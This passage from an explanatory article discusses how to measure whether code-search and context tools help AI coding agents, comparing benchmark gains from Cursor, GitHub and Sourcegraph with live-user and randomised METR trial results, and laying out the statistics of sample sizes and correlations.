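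In a later comparison on nine of the tasks, Sourcegraph reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.698 with Sourcegraph's tools, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 0.568 with local code. This comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed, because the models also differed.

### Cursor's two measurements

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, has measured the same tool on questions and with real users. In November 2025, Heule, Jia and Jain, in *Improving agent with semantic search*, described a search tool that finds code by meaning, so that "where do we handle authentication?" can find the right function even if it does not contain that word. They tested it in two ways:

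| | Question benchmark | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent received | Questions about codebases with known answers | Users' own requests |
| Comparison | With and without semantic search | Two groups of users, one with semantic search |
| Main measure | Correct answers | Agent-written code that stays in the codebase |
| Result | 12.5% higher accuracy on average (6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model) | 0.3% higher retention, or 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files |

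Users without semantic search also sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that expressed dissatisfaction. The post doesn't state whether the live results are relative changes or percentage points, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Heule and colleagues explain that the live effect is smaller because the experiment covers all requests, including those that need no search. This must account for some of the gap, but probably not all. If the tool raised retention by 12.5% on requests that need search and did nothing for the rest, only 2.4% of requests would need search (0.3 / 12.5). That seems far too low, because coding agents search and read code all the time.

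The rest of the gap probably comes from the two tests measuring different things. An agent whose first search fails to find the code can try another, and the developer keeps the result either way. In that case, the tool saves time without affecting retention. Developers also delete correct code when their plans change and keep code with bugs they haven't noticed. A 12.5% gain in correct answers doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in retained code, even for requests that depend heavily on search.

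The live experiment is the better guide to what users gain, because it used their own requests. Stribling's *Securely indexing large codebases*, a later Cursor post, repeats the larger figure of 12.5% but describes the live results without giving figures. GitHub, another seller, reports a similarly modest effect on complete tasks. Its *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) gives a 2% saving in time per task with no change in quality, but doesn't describe the test.

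### Randomising developers' own tasks

METR's randomised trial of AI tools shows how to measure the tools' effects on natural work without access to a company's users. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks were real work, and the random draw kept developers from saving the easier ones for AI.

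Developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. The result is weak evidence about current agents, but the mistaken estimates are a good reason to measure time directly instead of asking users whether a tool helped.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, over more than 800 tasks, AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part. One participant completed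 none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to think these estimates are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates.

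A trial of a context tool can avoid much of the selection problem, because developers keep their agent in both conditions. Software can switch the tool on or off at random for each task without showing developers which condition they are in, so they have little reason to withhold tasks.

The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, a team would need almost 1,600 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the usual 5% threshold. With 200 in each, it could reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more. Replaying the same past tasks with and without the tool takes fewer tasks. If the outcome changes on a fifth of them, as it did with the syntax-tree map on SWE-bench Pro, about 620 are enough to detect the same 5-point gain. But replayed tasks have the same wording and selection problems as any test built from past work.

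### Comparing suite gains with field gains

A field gain is a tool's effect on complete tasks, measured in a live trial or on replayed work. To find out whether a suite predicts it, evaluators need the suite gain and the field gain for several tools or versions of a tool. They should finalize the questions first and use the same agent and model throughout. They can then plot each tool's suite gain against its field gain.

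The slope of the line through those points matters as much as the correlation, because a suite can rank tools perfectly and still greatly exaggerate the differences between them. If the field gain rises by 0.2 points for each point of suite gain, a tool that scores 10 points higher than another on the suite should do about 2 points better on real tasks.

Two tools always give a perfect correlation, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Three are hardly better. If suite gains and field gains were unrelated, three tools would still produce a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. The correlation has to be at least this strong to be statistically significant at the 5% level:

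| Number of tools | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

The results from Sepidband and colleagues show that a small comparison can be unstable. Across the five maps, the gain in finding faults has a correlation of +0.28 with the change in the SWE-bench Pro resolve rate. Without the combined map, the correlation is −0.95, so removing one tool changes the apparent relationship between better search and better repairs from weakly positive to strongly negative. The two benchmarks also use different repositories, which could weaken a real relationship.

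Evaluators need about 29 tools for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 14 for a true correlation of 0.7. Measurement error raises these numbers. Suppose true field gains have a standard deviation of 3 points across tools, but each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. Even with perfectly measured suite gains, a true correlation of 0.8 will then appear to be about 0.48. In that case, testing each tool on more tasks helps as much as adding tools.

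Versions of one tool are easier to obtain than separate tools, but they are not independent. Ten releases of the same code graph may share strengths, so a relationship between suite scores and finished work found among them may not hold for a tool that summarises documentation. It helps to include versions that should differ a lot, such as one with half the graph missing, and a placebo that returns true but irrelevant facts.

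Comparing different models is no substitute for comparing tools. Raghavendra and colleagues publish scores for questions, test writing and refactoring, so anyone could correlate them across models, but the result would mostly show whether strong models are good at everything. A model's scores can also differ widely between benchmarks. When Raghavendra and colleagues released their questions, models with reported scores above 80% on SWE-bench scored about 35% on them, partly because an answer had to meet every criterion to count as correct.

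A team with only one tool can compare tasks instead. For each coding task, the team writes a few questions that an agent would need to answer to make the change. It then runs the agent on the questions and on the task, with and without the tool. If the tool helps by improving the agent's answers, the tasks the agent completes only with the tool should mostly be those where its answers also improved. Using 100 tasks gives the team 100 data points instead of one, but the conclusion applies only to that tool.

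The team can also skip the tool and give the agent correct answers to the suite's questions, as Lin and colleagues did. The team should compare the results with those from a second attempt without answers and from an attempt with correct but irrelevant answers. If correct, relevant answers don't help the agent finish more tasks, a tool that supplies them probably won't either.
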